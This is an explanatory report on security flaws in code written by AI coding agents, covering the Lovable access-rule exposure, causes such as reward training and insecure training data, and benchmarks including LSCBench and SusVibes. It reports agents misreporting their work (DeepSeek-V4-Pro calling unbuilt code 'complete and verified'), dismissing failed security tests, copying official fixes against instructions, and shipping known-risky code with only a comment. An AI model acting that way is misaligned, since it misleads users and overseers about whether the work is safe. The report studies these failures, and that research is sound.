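Two outsiders counted how many sites built with Lovable lacked access rules. Their search began with Linkable, a Lovable site that turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages, according to *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025). In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found that anyone could obtain Linkable's whole table of users, including about 500 email addresses, by altering one request from the browser.

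On many websites, the browser asks the site's server for information, and the server decides which records to fetch. In Lovable's applications, as Palmer (2025) explains in *CVE-2025-48757*, the browser instead sent its requests straight to the database, using a key that every visitor received. This can be safe, but the data's safety then depends on row-level security, a set of rules inside the database about who may read or change each row. In the candle shop, one such rule would let customers read only the orders placed from their own account. Where a table had no rule, or one that was too loose, a visitor could retrieve every row.

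Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, then wrote a script to test the projects in Lovable's public showcase. Of 1,645 projects, 170 (about 10%) exposed data, including names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for other services. The script looked only at home pages and didn't log in, so it may well have missed other exposed tables. The showcase wasn't a random sample of Lovable's sites, though one might expect Lovable to display its better ones.

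In May, they ran the test most relevant to a shop. They returned to Linkable, which by then charged $2, and added a record to its database with the payment status set to "paid", without paying through Stripe.

Lovable had released a security scan a month earlier. By Palmer's account, it checked only whether a table had an access rule, so a rule that let everyone read everything would have passed. A shop owner could reasonably have felt reassured by a clean scan when the site might still have been exposing every order.

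The flaw has an entry in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. The copy kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. It also records that Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. But according to the formal notice that Palmer reproduces, the rules could be too loose by default if the user didn't ask for them. Lovable's position therefore made users responsible for a protection they had to know about to request.

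An engineer at Palantir independently discovered the flaw and demonstrated it in public that April, so the finding doesn't depend on the word of Palmer, who worked for a competitor and had an obvious interest in finding it. The official entry covers Lovable up to April 15, 2025, and doesn't show how the product behaves today.

### Why agents leave these gaps

The audit can show what an agent left out, but it is harder to establish why. Researchers have blamed how developers train the models, the code used for training, the agents' poor memory and the users' inability to check the work. These explanations could all be true, but the evidence for them varies considerably.

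#### Training that rewards working code

Developers train coding models partly by trial and error. The model writes a program, automated tests run it, and training makes code that passes more likely. If the tests check only that the feature works, the model can leave out a permission check and still get the reward, but it loses the reward if a check blocks a legitimate order. A model trained this way might well learn to delete the signature check from the earlier example.

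In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained two small models in six ways, always giving half the reward for working code and half for some measure of security. The larger model's programs were both working and secure 54.5% of the time when that measure was another model's judgment of the code, compared with 68.7% when it came from attacking the running program. With two of the measures, the smaller model's reward kept rising while its share of secure, working programs eventually fell.

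The choice of reward clearly matters, but all six rewards included security, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when training rewards working code alone. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) comes closer to testing that. In that study, a standard form of reward training with no explicit security goal lowered one of the scores by 2.0% from its starting point, a small drop in a single experiment.

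Tests of finished agents don't establish the cause either. In a test by Le and colleagues on existing software projects, an agent running GPT-5.4 met the functional standard on 93% of tasks and the security standard on 28%. Training that ignored security could produce this gap, but so could several other causes. The training explanation is plausible and fits the demo designs and careless repairs in the audit especially well, but it still hasn't been tested directly on a current commercial agent.

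#### Insecure examples in the training data

Models learn to program from enormous amounts of public code, much of it insecure. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia, 2025) tested whether this matters by training one model on an ordinary collection of code and another on the same collection after removing programs with detectable vulnerabilities. The second model wrote code with fewer security problems and was about as good at producing correct programs. Because the experiment changed the data and kept the task the same, it is good evidence that insecure training code makes a model's own code less secure.

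Other research supports the idea less directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. Shared training data would explain that, but so would similar training methods. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) also found weaknesses in the code of every model it tested and suggests, as an interpretation of its results, that they came from the training data.

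*Poison with Style* (2026), however, reports that further training on vulnerable public code did not significantly increase some dangerous flaws in the code models wrote, including one that lets attackers slip commands into a database. The paper attributes the low rates to the models' earlier safety training. Training can also make code less secure without using examples of bad code. In an experiment in *SoK* (2025), further training on text that wasn't code made models write more vulnerable programs, even when the programs still worked.

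Cleaner data would probably help most with flaws that are visible in a few lines of code, such as the gift message that runs as a program. Whether it would have helped Jerry's Store is less clear. A folder open to everyone is the correct way to publish a public web page, and it is wrong for a dashboard stored beside a file of card numbers only because of what the site is for. Ignorance also doesn't explain every flaw. In a later experiment by Deng and colleagues, agents sometimes recognized a risk and delivered the insecure code anyway.

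#### Forgotten context

An owner might tell the agent in the first week that only staff may see customers' addresses. In the third week, the owner asks for a printable packing list, and the agent puts it at a web address anyone can open. The audit attributes 160 flaws, or 13.5%, to lapses of this kind. In 110 of them, agents applied a protection in some places but not others, and in the other 50, they postponed a task and never finished it.

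Forgetting has the most direct experimental evidence of the four explanations. In *PRECEPT*, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026) showed Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code the security tests their code had failed, and the agents fixed 85.7% of the flaws. In a new session, the agents received another task that invited the same type of flaw. They introduced it 26.7% of the time, barely less than the 27.5% for agents that had never seen the earlier failure.

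When the fix was still in the same conversation, the rate on a variant of the original task fell from 36.7% to 13.9%. On a different task with the same type of flaw, it didn't fall. The agents had remembered the particular repair but hadn't learned a general rule from it. Their memory features could have carried the lesson into the next session, but none of the agents used them unprompted. When the researchers asked the agents for notes, nearly half of the notes tied the lesson to details of the task they had just finished.

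All three agents ran on the same model, Qwen3.6, so the exact rates may not hold for stronger models. Details can also get lost when a conversation takes several turns, which is how people usually build a shop. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 model handled oversized messages correctly when it received all the instructions at once, but left out the check when the same work was spread over several turns.

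Still, forgetting can't explain most of the gaps. The agents that had nothing to forget introduced the flaw in 27.5% of runs, and when a shop owner never mentions security, the agent has no security instruction to forget.

#### Users who cannot review the work

Once a program has flaws, they may remain because the user can't read code. Deng and colleagues point out that conventional software teams also write temporary code and forget their plans, but catch many of these mistakes in reviews and release checks. Half of the applications in their collection went from first change to last within just over eight days, which leaves little time for such checks.

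Some evidence suggests that working with an AI makes people worse judges of security. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a controlled study in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Even people who can read code don't always review it. Guo and colleagues cite a finding that 58.2% of the changes agents proposed to popular GitHub projects received no explicit review, though those projects presumably have programmers who could review them.

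Nobody seems to have measured how much difference the user's skill makes. Deng and colleagues didn't record who had built each application, so they can't say whether programmers' sites had fewer flaws than sites built by people like the shop owner. Researchers could test this directly by giving both groups the same unfinished online shop, asking them to get it ready for customers, and counting the flaws that remained. The programmers might not do much better unless somebody told them to look for security problems, since some freelancers in Naiakshina's study left passwords unprotected.

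## Test results when only working features are requested

The audit of live applications couldn't recover what users had typed, so it can't show what agents do when nobody mentions security. Researchers can test this by writing requests that leave out security, then attacking the code the agents write.

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models only for working features. Their benchmark, LSCBench, is a fixed set of 450 tasks for comparing models. The models' code usually worked, but even the best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure on only 25.1% of the tasks. The problem dates back to at least 2021, when a study that Wu and colleagues cite found that about 40% of the security-relevant code suggested by GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant, was vulnerable.

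### How 150 real flaws became 450 tasks

Each task is based on a flaw in real software. Of the 150 flaws, 115 came from public vulnerability records, and five security experts reconstructed the other 35 from Java programs at their own companies. For each flaw, the researchers had a vulnerable version of the program and a repaired one.

The researchers deleted the code around each flaw and had an agent rewrite it from a description. They made three tasks from each flaw to see whether the amount of missing code mattered. The smallest task removed only the affected functions, which are named blocks of code that each do one job (155 lines on average). A larger task removed the affected files (1,782 lines), and the largest removed much or all of the project's code (4,120 lines).

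The descriptions had to be complete without revealing the flaw. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max drafted them from the vulnerable program without seeing the repair, and was instructed to give no security advice, good or bad. Another agent, which could see the repair, then corrected any sentence that hinted at the repair or forced the coding agent to repeat the flaw, and the five experts did the same after it. The descriptions are far longer than the shop owner's one sentence, at about 250 lines for the smallest tasks, but they also cover only what the software must do.

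The coding agents never saw the tests. The functional tests check that the program does its job, and the security tests attack the running program and check whether the attack succeeds. The researchers first ran both sets on the two existing versions. The vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both. They also pasted the repair into the vulnerable version as comments, which a computer ignores, and dropped any task whose security tests then passed.

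The agents worked without internet access or anyone to question, and had one attempt at each task.

### How much of the working code was secure

Five of the six models wrote working code for about 90% of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so for 73.6%. The code both worked and resisted the attacks on far fewer tasks, from 16.4% for Kimi-K3 to 25.1% for Claude Fable 5.

Those percentages include tasks on which the code didn't work. A shop owner would send broken code back, so the share of working code that was secure is more useful. GPT-5.6-Sol's code worked on 401 of the 450 tasks (89.1%). It was also secure on 111 of them, which is 24.7% of all tasks and about 28% of those where the code worked. The other 290 programs would have looked finished to anyone who tried them, but they all failed the security tests.

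A model that produces working code more often doesn't necessarily produce safer code. Kimi-K3 had the highest functional score of the six models, at 91.3%, but only 18% of its working code was secure, the lowest share of any model. Taking more steps didn't necessarily make code more secure either. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps per task, and three models that took about twice as many had lower security scores.

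Larger tasks produced more broken code, but the code was not less secure. GPT-5.6-Sol's share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 20.0% on the smallest tasks to 30.7% on the largest. Wu and colleagues suggest that when only a small piece is missing, the agent tends to follow the surrounding code and restore the original design, including its flaw, while an agent that writes a larger part can choose its own design. The six models scored between 16.0% and 30.7% on the largest tasks, which are the most like building a shop from scratch.

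Success on one task was weak evidence that a model understood the flaw. Claude Fable 5 avoided only 18 of the 150 flaws in all three versions of the task. Different models also succeeded on different tasks. On 198 tasks, at least one of the six models wrote code that was both working and secure, compared with 113 for the best single model, so a second model might catch some of the first one's mistakes. None of the six wrote such code on the other 252 tasks.

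### Rules that the code does not reveal

The results varied widely by type of flaw. The percentages below combine all six models, and the examples show how each type could appear in the card shop.

| Type of flaw | Working and secure | What it could mean for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 34.3% | A damaged product photo crashes the program that resizes it. |
| Paths and files | 24.3% | A customer uploads a file that the server then runs as a program. |
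| Injection | 23.9% | A gift message runs as a program in the owner's browser. |
| Deserialization (unsafe reading of stored data) | 19.0% | A product list from a stranger makes the server run the stranger's commands. |
| Access control | 18.3% | One customer opens another's order. |
| Input validation | 14.6% | The shop accepts an order for minus three candles. |
| Server-side request forgery | 2.4% | A customer gets the server to fetch a private page that only the server can reach. |
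| Information exposure | 0.7% | A password or card number appears in a log. |

The defense against a memory flaw usually belongs in the few lines that the agent is writing. For example, a program that reads the first item in a list should check that the list isn't empty. A careful programmer includes that check even without thinking about attackers, and in one LSCBench task five of the six models included it.

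The code that fetches an order, by contrast, doesn't show who may read it. Seven of the flaws in LSCBench let users reach records they shouldn't by changing an identifier, as a candle customer might change 1041 to 1042. On the tasks that test for these flaws, the models' code worked in 98.4% of attempts, but it was both working and secure in only 19.8%.

Only one of the 144 attempts at the information exposure tasks was both working and secure. In one of those tasks, the agents had to restore some settings, including a password, in syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. According to the task description, syft includes these settings in its reports, and the agents could choose how to label them. All six models copied the labels on the neighboring settings, so the password appeared in reports that people publish. A different label would have kept it out. Claude Fable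 5 confirmed that the new settings appeared in the reports and treated this as correct.

Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well, and don't anticipate how people will use or attack it. This explains the ranking well, but it is too lenient on the agents in the syft case, where the setting's name included the word "password". On a site that takes credit cards, an agent that follows the existing code's conventions could write card numbers to the error log because all the other fields from the checkout form go there.

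The two lowest scores are each based on only seven or eight flaws, and a different selection could easily change the percentages. But no model did well on either type of flaw, so the weakness is probably real.

### An import feature that passed every functional test

In one LSCBench task, an agent worked diligently without noticing a flaw. It had to rewrite the import and export feature of a program that stores settings for other software. The feature exports the settings as a ZIP archive of text files and can read such an archive back in.

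The text files use a format called YAML. Besides ordinary values, a YAML file can contain a tag that makes the program reading it create a software object, such as one that writes to the disk. The standard reader in the Java library follows these tags, so anyone who can upload an archive can make the server do things its owner never intended. The same library has a safe reader that rejects them. The description only required the program to parse each entry as YAML, and left the choice of reader to the agent.

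Kimi-K3 chose the standard reader. It then wrote its own tests and found that a corrupt archive would produce a false report of success. It fixed this and continued until all 33 of its checks passed. The feature also passed the 14 hidden functional tests. Then the security tests uploaded archives with malicious tags, and all four attacks succeeded. Kimi-K3 had tested corrupt and well-formed archives, but no malicious ones.

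Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the safe reader and passed every test. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 used the unsafe reader, as Kimi-K3 did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also used the unsafe reader, but its code never ran because the code called an operation that does not exist. When the build failed, the agent attributed the failure to the lack of internet access, reread its file and declared it "complete and verified against all spec requirements". A shop owner could easily receive the same assurance about an untested checkout.

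### What experts found in 120 failures

The security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found different habits behind them:

- Kimi-K3 treated the description as a complete list of duties. When its own tests revealed a security problem, it sometimes argued that the test was too strict.
- GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the original project's code from memory, along with its flaw. Claude Fable 5 did this most, and it also lost some attempts because Anthropic's safety filter rejected the work.
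- GLM-5.3 tended to allow everything when the description was unclear, and wrote some checks that the program never used.
- DeepSeek-V4-Pro left out basic defenses and often blamed the environment when it should have run the build.
- Qwen3.8-Max mostly failed because its programs froze or ran too slowly.

Twenty attempts are too few to rank the models by how they usually behave, and some of these failures have nothing to do with security. But the copying from memory fits the earlier evidence that models learn insecure code from public examples. It also means a more capable model might reproduce an old flaw more accurately.

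### What LSCBench cannot tell a shop owner

Every LSCBench task is based on a known security flaw, and the researchers favored public flaws that needed larger repairs in larger projects. They would not have included a simple task such as a page showing the shop's opening hours. Claude Fable 5's 25.1% score therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the code it writes is broken or insecure. The score may also overstate how often the code is secure, because the security tests target the known flaw and the new code may contain others.

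The setting also differs from a shop owner's. The agents could not ask questions, such as whether the reports should include the password. They were filling gaps in existing software and had no internet access, so they couldn't hand a risky job to an outside company, as an agent does when it picks a payment gateway. The researchers deliberately left security out of the descriptions, and most of the models they retested did considerably better with a one-sentence reminder about it, which the next section examines.

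Newer versions of several of these models have since come out. Alibaba employs many of the researchers and makes one of the models, Qwen3.8-Max. That model also helped write the tests, but it ranked in the middle, so there is little sign that either connection gave it an advantage.

### Features that human programmers first got wrong

An earlier benchmark, SusVibes, showed a similar gap between working and secure code. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a set of repairs to 100 public Python projects, removed each affected feature and had agents write it again. SWE-agent, a research tool for running coding agents, produced working code for 57% of the 186 tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet. Its code both worked and passed the security tests on only 11.8% of the tasks, so about four in five of the working solutions were insecure.

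In one task, the agent had to rebuild the part of a library that keeps visitors logged in. Gemini 2.5 Pro's version recorded how long a login should last but never checked whether that time had passed. A thief with an old copy of a visitor's login data could still use the account months later.

The SusVibes task descriptions didn't mention security, but the main runs added a general instruction to follow good security practice, so SusVibes isn't a pure test of requests that ignore security. Without that instruction, the agents might have done worse. More specific warnings helped only slightly, as the next section explains.

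*Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports results for newer models on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor had the highest functional score, 84.4%, but only 7.8% of its solutions were also secure. GPT-5.4 in Codex had the best security score, 17.3%. Some agents copied the official fix from the project's change history, although they had been told not to look there. SWE-agent with Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 163 of the 200 tasks. Compagna excluded these results from the scores.

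Compagna's article, published on the website of Endor Labs, which sells security products, states that the best agents produce vulnerable code about 83% of the time. That figure appears to include all of GPT-5.4's solutions except the 17.3% that both worked and were secure, so it includes code that didn't work. Among GPT-5.4's working solutions, about 72% were insecure. The same calculation gives about 91% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor, the agent that produced working code most often, so the 83% figure understates the problem for that agent.

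### Complete applications, including a shop

LSCBench and SusVibes have agents work in existing projects. In December 2025, the security company Tenzai had Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin each build three whole applications. These were a shop, a forum and a file server, according to *Tenzai's Head-to-Head Test of Five Vibe-Coders*, a blogger's summary of Tenzai's report.

The prompts specified the features and the programming tools but gave no security guidelines, according to the abstract of a talk on the study at AppSec Day Israel (2026). Tenzai searched the code with automated scanners, attacked the running applications with AI agents, and had people verify every finding. SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications, an average of 4.6 each. The talk abstract gives the total as 70.

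Several of the flaws would matter to a candle shop. Four of the five agents wrote applications that let customers order a negative quantity, which could turn a bill into a credit. Three accepted products with negative prices. According to the blogger's summary, Codex's shop checked who owned an order only when the user's role was "shopper", so users with other roles could read everyone's orders. Only Claude Code's application limited repeated attempts to guess a password, and Tenzai's attacking agent got around the limit.

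The agents did much better where their programming tools had built-in protections. Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, and no way to run a malicious program in another visitor's browser. But the abstract reports that the agents handled complicated permissions badly "despite clear and detailed guidance in our prompts", so some of the flaws arose because the agents failed to follow instructions they had received.

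Tenzai researcher Ori David told Holmes and McLaughlin, in *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws*, that the company originally wanted to find out which tool was best for security. The totals were close, ranging from 13 flaws for three of the tools to 16 for Claude Code.

DryRun Security, another security company, published a similar test in March 2026. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each built a website for tracking children's allergies and an online racing game. They worked in stages and submitted each batch of code as a pull request, the usual way for programmers to propose a change for review. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports at least one vulnerability in 26 of the 30 pull requests, or 87%.

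In the racing game, all three agents wrote code that trusted scores and account balances sent by the player's browser. A checkout with the same flaw would let the customer's browser set the price. Every project also contained code to limit repeated requests, but no agent had connected it to the application, so it never ran. An owner who asked whether the site had such code might well be told, correctly, that it did, without learning that it was unused.

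DryRun's total of 143 issues warrants more caution. The final scans of the six finished applications found 53 issues in all, and the allergy website had nine issues before the agents started. The total of 143 probably includes problems that the agents later fixed, and it may count others more than once. DryRun's own AI reviewer checked every pull request, and Help Net Security mentions no human check of its findings.

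### Why the percentages differ

*The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) gives a much more favorable impression. Ong and Vikati had the two agents build the same web application 12 times with the security choices left open, then tried 33 attacks on the finished code. The agents scored 92% to 96% with one set of programming tools, FastAPI, and 73% to 75% with another, Next.js.

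| Test | What the agents wrote | Result | How the testers found flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 450 missing parts of real projects | 16.4–25.1% of tasks working and secure | An attack on the known flaw |
| Zhao and colleagues | 186 missing features in Python projects | 11.8% working and secure, with the agent that had the most working solutions | Security tests based on the original repair |
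| Tenzai | 15 whole applications | 69 vulnerabilities | Scanners, attacking agents and human verification |
| DryRun | 30 pull requests for two applications | 87% with at least one vulnerability | DryRun's own AI reviewer |
| Ong and Vikati | 12 versions of a web application | 73–96% on the attack tests | 33 fixed attacks |

Much of the difference comes from whether the percentage is a share of attacks or a share of applications. Suppose an application has a 95% chance of resisting each of 33 attacks, independently of the others. Its chance of resisting all of them is 0.95 to the 33rd power, or about 18%. One tester could truthfully report that the agent's code stopped 95% of attacks, and another that 82% of its applications had at least one hole. Real flaws aren't independent, so the actual figures would differ from this example. But a thief needs only one hole to get in, so the shop owner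 should care more about the share of applications that have one.

The choice of tasks affects the results just as much. Tenzai found no exploitable SQL injection in 15 new applications, while fewer than a quarter of the working solutions to LSCBench's SQL injection tasks were secure. A new shop built with modern tools gets the standard protection almost automatically, but LSCBench's tasks start from cases where that protection had already failed or nobody had used it. Tenzai's result is therefore the better guide to how secure a new shop's ordinary database queries will be, while LSCBench's is more relevant when a feature needs something unusual.

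Tools with more built-in protection also raise an agent's score. Amplifying, which published Ong and Vikati's test, attributes about half the gap between FastAPI and Next.js to FastAPI's built-in protections. But neither set of tools made up for everything the prompts left out. None of the 12 versions limited repeated requests, and nine accepted the single letter "a" as a password.

Tenzai, DryRun and Endor Labs all sell ways to find or prevent these flaws, so alarming results help their business. But Zhao and colleagues, most of whom work at universities, also found that agents often leave flaws in working code. The vendors' exact totals are less certain because they depend on what each company chose to count as a vulnerability.

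### How human programmers compare

None of these five tests gave the same work to human programmers. Zhao and colleagues chose the features in SusVibes because a human had already written an insecure version of each one. Humans therefore score zero by design, and the agents' 11.8% is not evidence that they write safer code than people do. If 100 programmers each write a login page and 95 do it safely, a benchmark built this way can use only the other five pages.

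The repaired versions aren't a fair comparison either. They pass all the tests, but the people who wrote them already knew about the flaw. An agent given the same bug report would probably do much better too.

Compagna advises companies to review an agent's code as they would that of "a prolific but junior developer". The advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that junior developers make as many mistakes as agents. The abstract of the Tenzai talk says human developers have an intuitive sense of how a business should work, but no human developers were tested.

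The earlier study of freelancers and password storage is the closest human equivalent of these tests, but the freelancers were doing a different job, so their results can't be compared with an agent's score. Humans may have an advantage on rules that come from everyday life. A freelancer who has never thought about password storage still knows that a customer can't buy a negative number of candles, but might forget to make the website refuse the order.

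## Writing security into the request

A shop owner can easily add a sentence about security to the request, even though they can't retrain the coding agent. Wu and colleagues tested such a sentence by ending each of the 450 LSCBench tasks with a request for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". They then reran four of their six models.

The sentence made a large difference to three of the models. The share of tasks with code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol, from 22.0% to 37.6% for Qwen3.8-Max, and from 21.3% to 38.2% for GLM-5.3. All three produced working code about as often as before. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1 points and produced working code slightly less often.

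The reminder raised the share of GPT-5.6-Sol's working programs that were secure from about 28% to 53%. That is a large improvement for one sentence, but nearly half of the working programs still failed the security tests.

The reminder helped with some types of flaw much more than others. The three models that improved reached about 50% on tasks involving memory, file paths and the unsafe reading of stored data. Their scores stayed near the bottom for information exposure, such as a password in a report, and for flaws that let a customer make the server fetch private pages. An agent can choose a safe way to read an uploaded file without knowing anything about the business, but it can't work out from "be secure" whether the person who packs the candles may see customers' phone numbers.

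GPT-5.6-Sol nearly doubled its score with a reminder that taught it nothing new, so it must already have known how to prevent many of the flaws. Wu and colleagues suggest that current models lack secure-coding knowledge even with a reminder, but that can be only part of the explanation.

### The same tasks in different words

Deng and colleagues compared several wordings of a request, using 70 vulnerabilities from their audit of live applications. These covered seven of the eight failure modes. For each one, the researchers restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared, asked an agent for the same feature, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw came back. None of the requests revealed what the researchers were looking for.

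In the baseline condition, GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range model with its standard tools and instructions, received a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. Each of the other seven conditions changed one thing. The researchers ran every combination three times, for 1,680 runs in all.

| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| None | 25.7% |
| The request says "ready for production" | 11.0% |
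| The request asks for well-structured code | 22.9% |
| The request asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% |
| The request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |
| The agent has a security-hardening skill, a set of standing instructions | 11.9% |
| A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 39.5% |
| A stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 26.2% |

The phrase "ready for production" more than halved the rate, even though it doesn't mention security. It worked especially well on security rules that the request had left out, where the flaw returned in 4 of 66 runs, compared with 16 at baseline. Flaws from demo-style shortcuts fell from 13 of 42 runs to 5, perhaps because the phrase rules out a demo.

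The phrase "ready for production" doesn't seem to correct a bad instruction. Four of the 70 flaws came from instructions that were themselves unsafe. These flaws returned in three of 12 runs with the phrase and one of 12 without it. Twelve runs are too few to show that the phrase did harm, but an owner who asks the agent to save card numbers shouldn't count on it to keep the agent from doing so.

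Asking the agent to review its changes hardly helped. The flaw returned in 50 of 210 runs, compared with 54 without the request, a difference that could easily be chance. The request didn't say what to look for, and an agent that checks only whether a shop works can miss the flaw. Deng and colleagues recommend a more specific check before launch, covering unfinished tasks, logins, permissions, user input and secret keys, but they didn't test it.

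Three identical runs gave different results in 22% of the combinations of flaw and condition, so an owner who gets a safe site could send the same request again and get an unsafe one. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent had recognized the risk. It often wrote a warning or a comment in the code instead of fixing the flaw.

#### Why technical detail made things worse

Detailed technical instructions nearly doubled the baseline rate and raised the rate for all seven failure modes. Deng and colleagues concluded from the records of the agents' work that the agents followed detailed requests more literally and relied less on their own judgment about security. Kimi-K3's behavior in LSCBench fits this explanation, since it treated the task description as a complete list of what it had to do.

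The researchers knew how each feature had originally worked, so the details in their requests may also have steered the agent back to the same flawed design without naming the flaw. A request that sounds expert might suggest that an expert will check the result. Or the agent may have had so many instructions to follow that it gave less attention to everything else.

The right advice depends on which explanation is correct. If the trouble comes from the agent obeying the request literally or from bad details in it, the owner should leave out technical methods but can safely write at length about what the site must prevent. If it comes from length alone, a long list of security requirements could cause the same trouble. Researchers could test this by giving agents two requests of equal length, one describing methods and the other describing results.

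### Adding a list of security requirements

Studies of long security lists suggest that length isn't the main problem. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security*, Andročec (2026) had Claude Code build two versions of each of six applications, including a shop. The two requests were identical except that one ended with ten general security requirements, such as checking permission for every record, keeping secret keys out of the code, and never storing passwords in readable form. The list was the same for all six applications and didn't identify where each was likely to go wrong.

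Andročec confirmed 51 problems in the plain versions and 24 in the versions with the list. In the shop, the number fell from seven to three. The versions with the list had no problems rated high or critical, while the plain versions had 13, including a secret written into the code that let an attacker forge an administrator's login.

Claude Code built each version only once, and Andročec alone judged the findings. Identical runs often gave different results in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, so luck may account for some of the gap. Still, the version with the list did better in all six pairs.

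A much larger follow-up published in November, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026), gave 100 application descriptions to both Claude Code and Codex, with and without a paragraph of security requirements. With the paragraph, automated scanners reported about a third fewer problems per application, and the reduction was similar for both agents. Claude Code took about twice as long when given the paragraph, but the typical application was still ready in under six minutes.

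Nobody checked whether an attacker could exploit what the scanners reported. Most of the improvement was in fairly routine settings, such as security headers, which restrict what a page can do in a visitor's browser. But high-severity findings in the applications' own code also fell, from 103 to 54.

The security paragraph also roughly doubled the number of ready-made packages that each application listed, from about three to more than six. High-severity warnings about known flaws in packages rose from 198 to 344. As a result, applications built with the paragraph had more high-severity findings in total than those built without it, and Andročec revised the earlier conclusion that such instructions eliminated high-severity findings. The number of warnings per package did not rise. Three packages accounted for all the warnings from newly added packages, and the 12 applications that used only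 safer alternatives for the same jobs had none.

Some of the extra packages supported features nobody had requested. The security paragraph told the agents how to store passwords and protect logins, and they often responded by building a login. Andročec compared 38 pairs of applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts. Of the 38 applications built with the paragraph, 36 included a login or session package, compared with 17 of those built without it. A candle shop owner who pastes in a standard security list could get customer accounts the shop doesn't need, along with a table of passwords to protect. Andročec advises fitting the security requirements to the application.

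#### What a detailed prompt still missed

Infinum's *Security Gaps in Vibe-Coded Applications* describes three applications that a tester built with Google's Gemini Pro, giving it more security guidance each time. The tester asked for a project tracker without mentioning security. Anyone could register as an administrator by changing the word "user" to "admin" in the data their browser sent.

The tester asked the AI to build a library of shared documents, designing every feature securely and following best practices. The application limited login attempts and handled most malicious text correctly. But its upload check relied on the browser's description of the file, so it could accept a harmful program labeled as a PDF.

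The most detailed prompt, for a site where hobbyists display their collections, named OWASP's security testing guide and required the AI to review all its code a second time. Logins and permissions were sound, but a user could enter text that became a command when somebody exported the list and opened it in a spreadsheet program. The attack needed certain settings and a victim who clicked through several warnings. Still, few people requesting a website would think to mention spreadsheets.

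Infinum concludes that more detailed security prompts led to better outcomes. The test can't establish that, because the three applications were different and the tester built each only once. The flaws it found are better evidence of what a careful prompt can still miss. Infinum recommends professional security tests as the remedy and also sells them, but the flaws are still real.

### Where specific warnings gained little

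The SusVibes results are much less encouraging. The main runs already included a general reminder about security. Zhao and colleagues then tested two warnings that were more specific on the same 186 tasks, using SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Warning | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| The agent first picks the likely types of flaw from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
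| The request names the type of flaw to avoid | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even when the request named the danger, the agent wrote secure, working code on only about six more tasks than it did without the warning. When the agent had to predict the danger itself, it picked about seven types of flaw per task, although usually only one was relevant. It still missed the relevant one at least a third of the time.

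The warnings made some insecure solutions secure, but they also led the agent to break features that had worked. This is less of a problem for the shop owner than the totals suggest, because the owner can see a broken feature and send it back. Among the working solutions, the share that were secure rose from about 21% to 29% when the agent picked the dangers itself, and to 27% when the request named them.

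*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on BaxBench, a set of tasks in which models write the server side of web applications. When the prompt didn't mention security, 65% of the working solutions withstood the attacks. When it included specific security requirements, 86% did. But fewer solutions worked, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. When a coding agent did the work, that number fell slightly. The samples are very small, but the results show the same pattern as SusVibes.

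*Broken by Default* (2026) found the smallest benefit from prompting. It told five models to follow security best practices and produce production-ready code, and the average share of vulnerable programs fell only from 64.8% to 60.8%. One model did slightly worse with the instructions. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old.

### What accounts for the different results

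The two studies disagree partly because they used different baselines. Wu and colleagues compared prompts containing a security reminder with prompts that didn't mention security, while Zhao and colleagues compared specific warnings with a reminder that was already there. SusVibes therefore suggests that naming the type of flaw adds little to a reminder, at least for that agent and model, but it doesn't show that the reminder itself is useless.

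Another explanation, from Andročec, is that instructions help more when an agent starts from nothing, because the agent is then choosing the login method, settings and packages, and a security requirement can influence all of them. In an existing project, somebody has already made those choices. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) supports this indirectly. It reports that agents write more secure code when the surrounding code contains the relevant protections, and that an instruction to follow existing conventions makes the surrounding code more influential. If the existing pages lack a permission check, an owner who asks for a new page "in the same style as the others" may get one that lacks it too.

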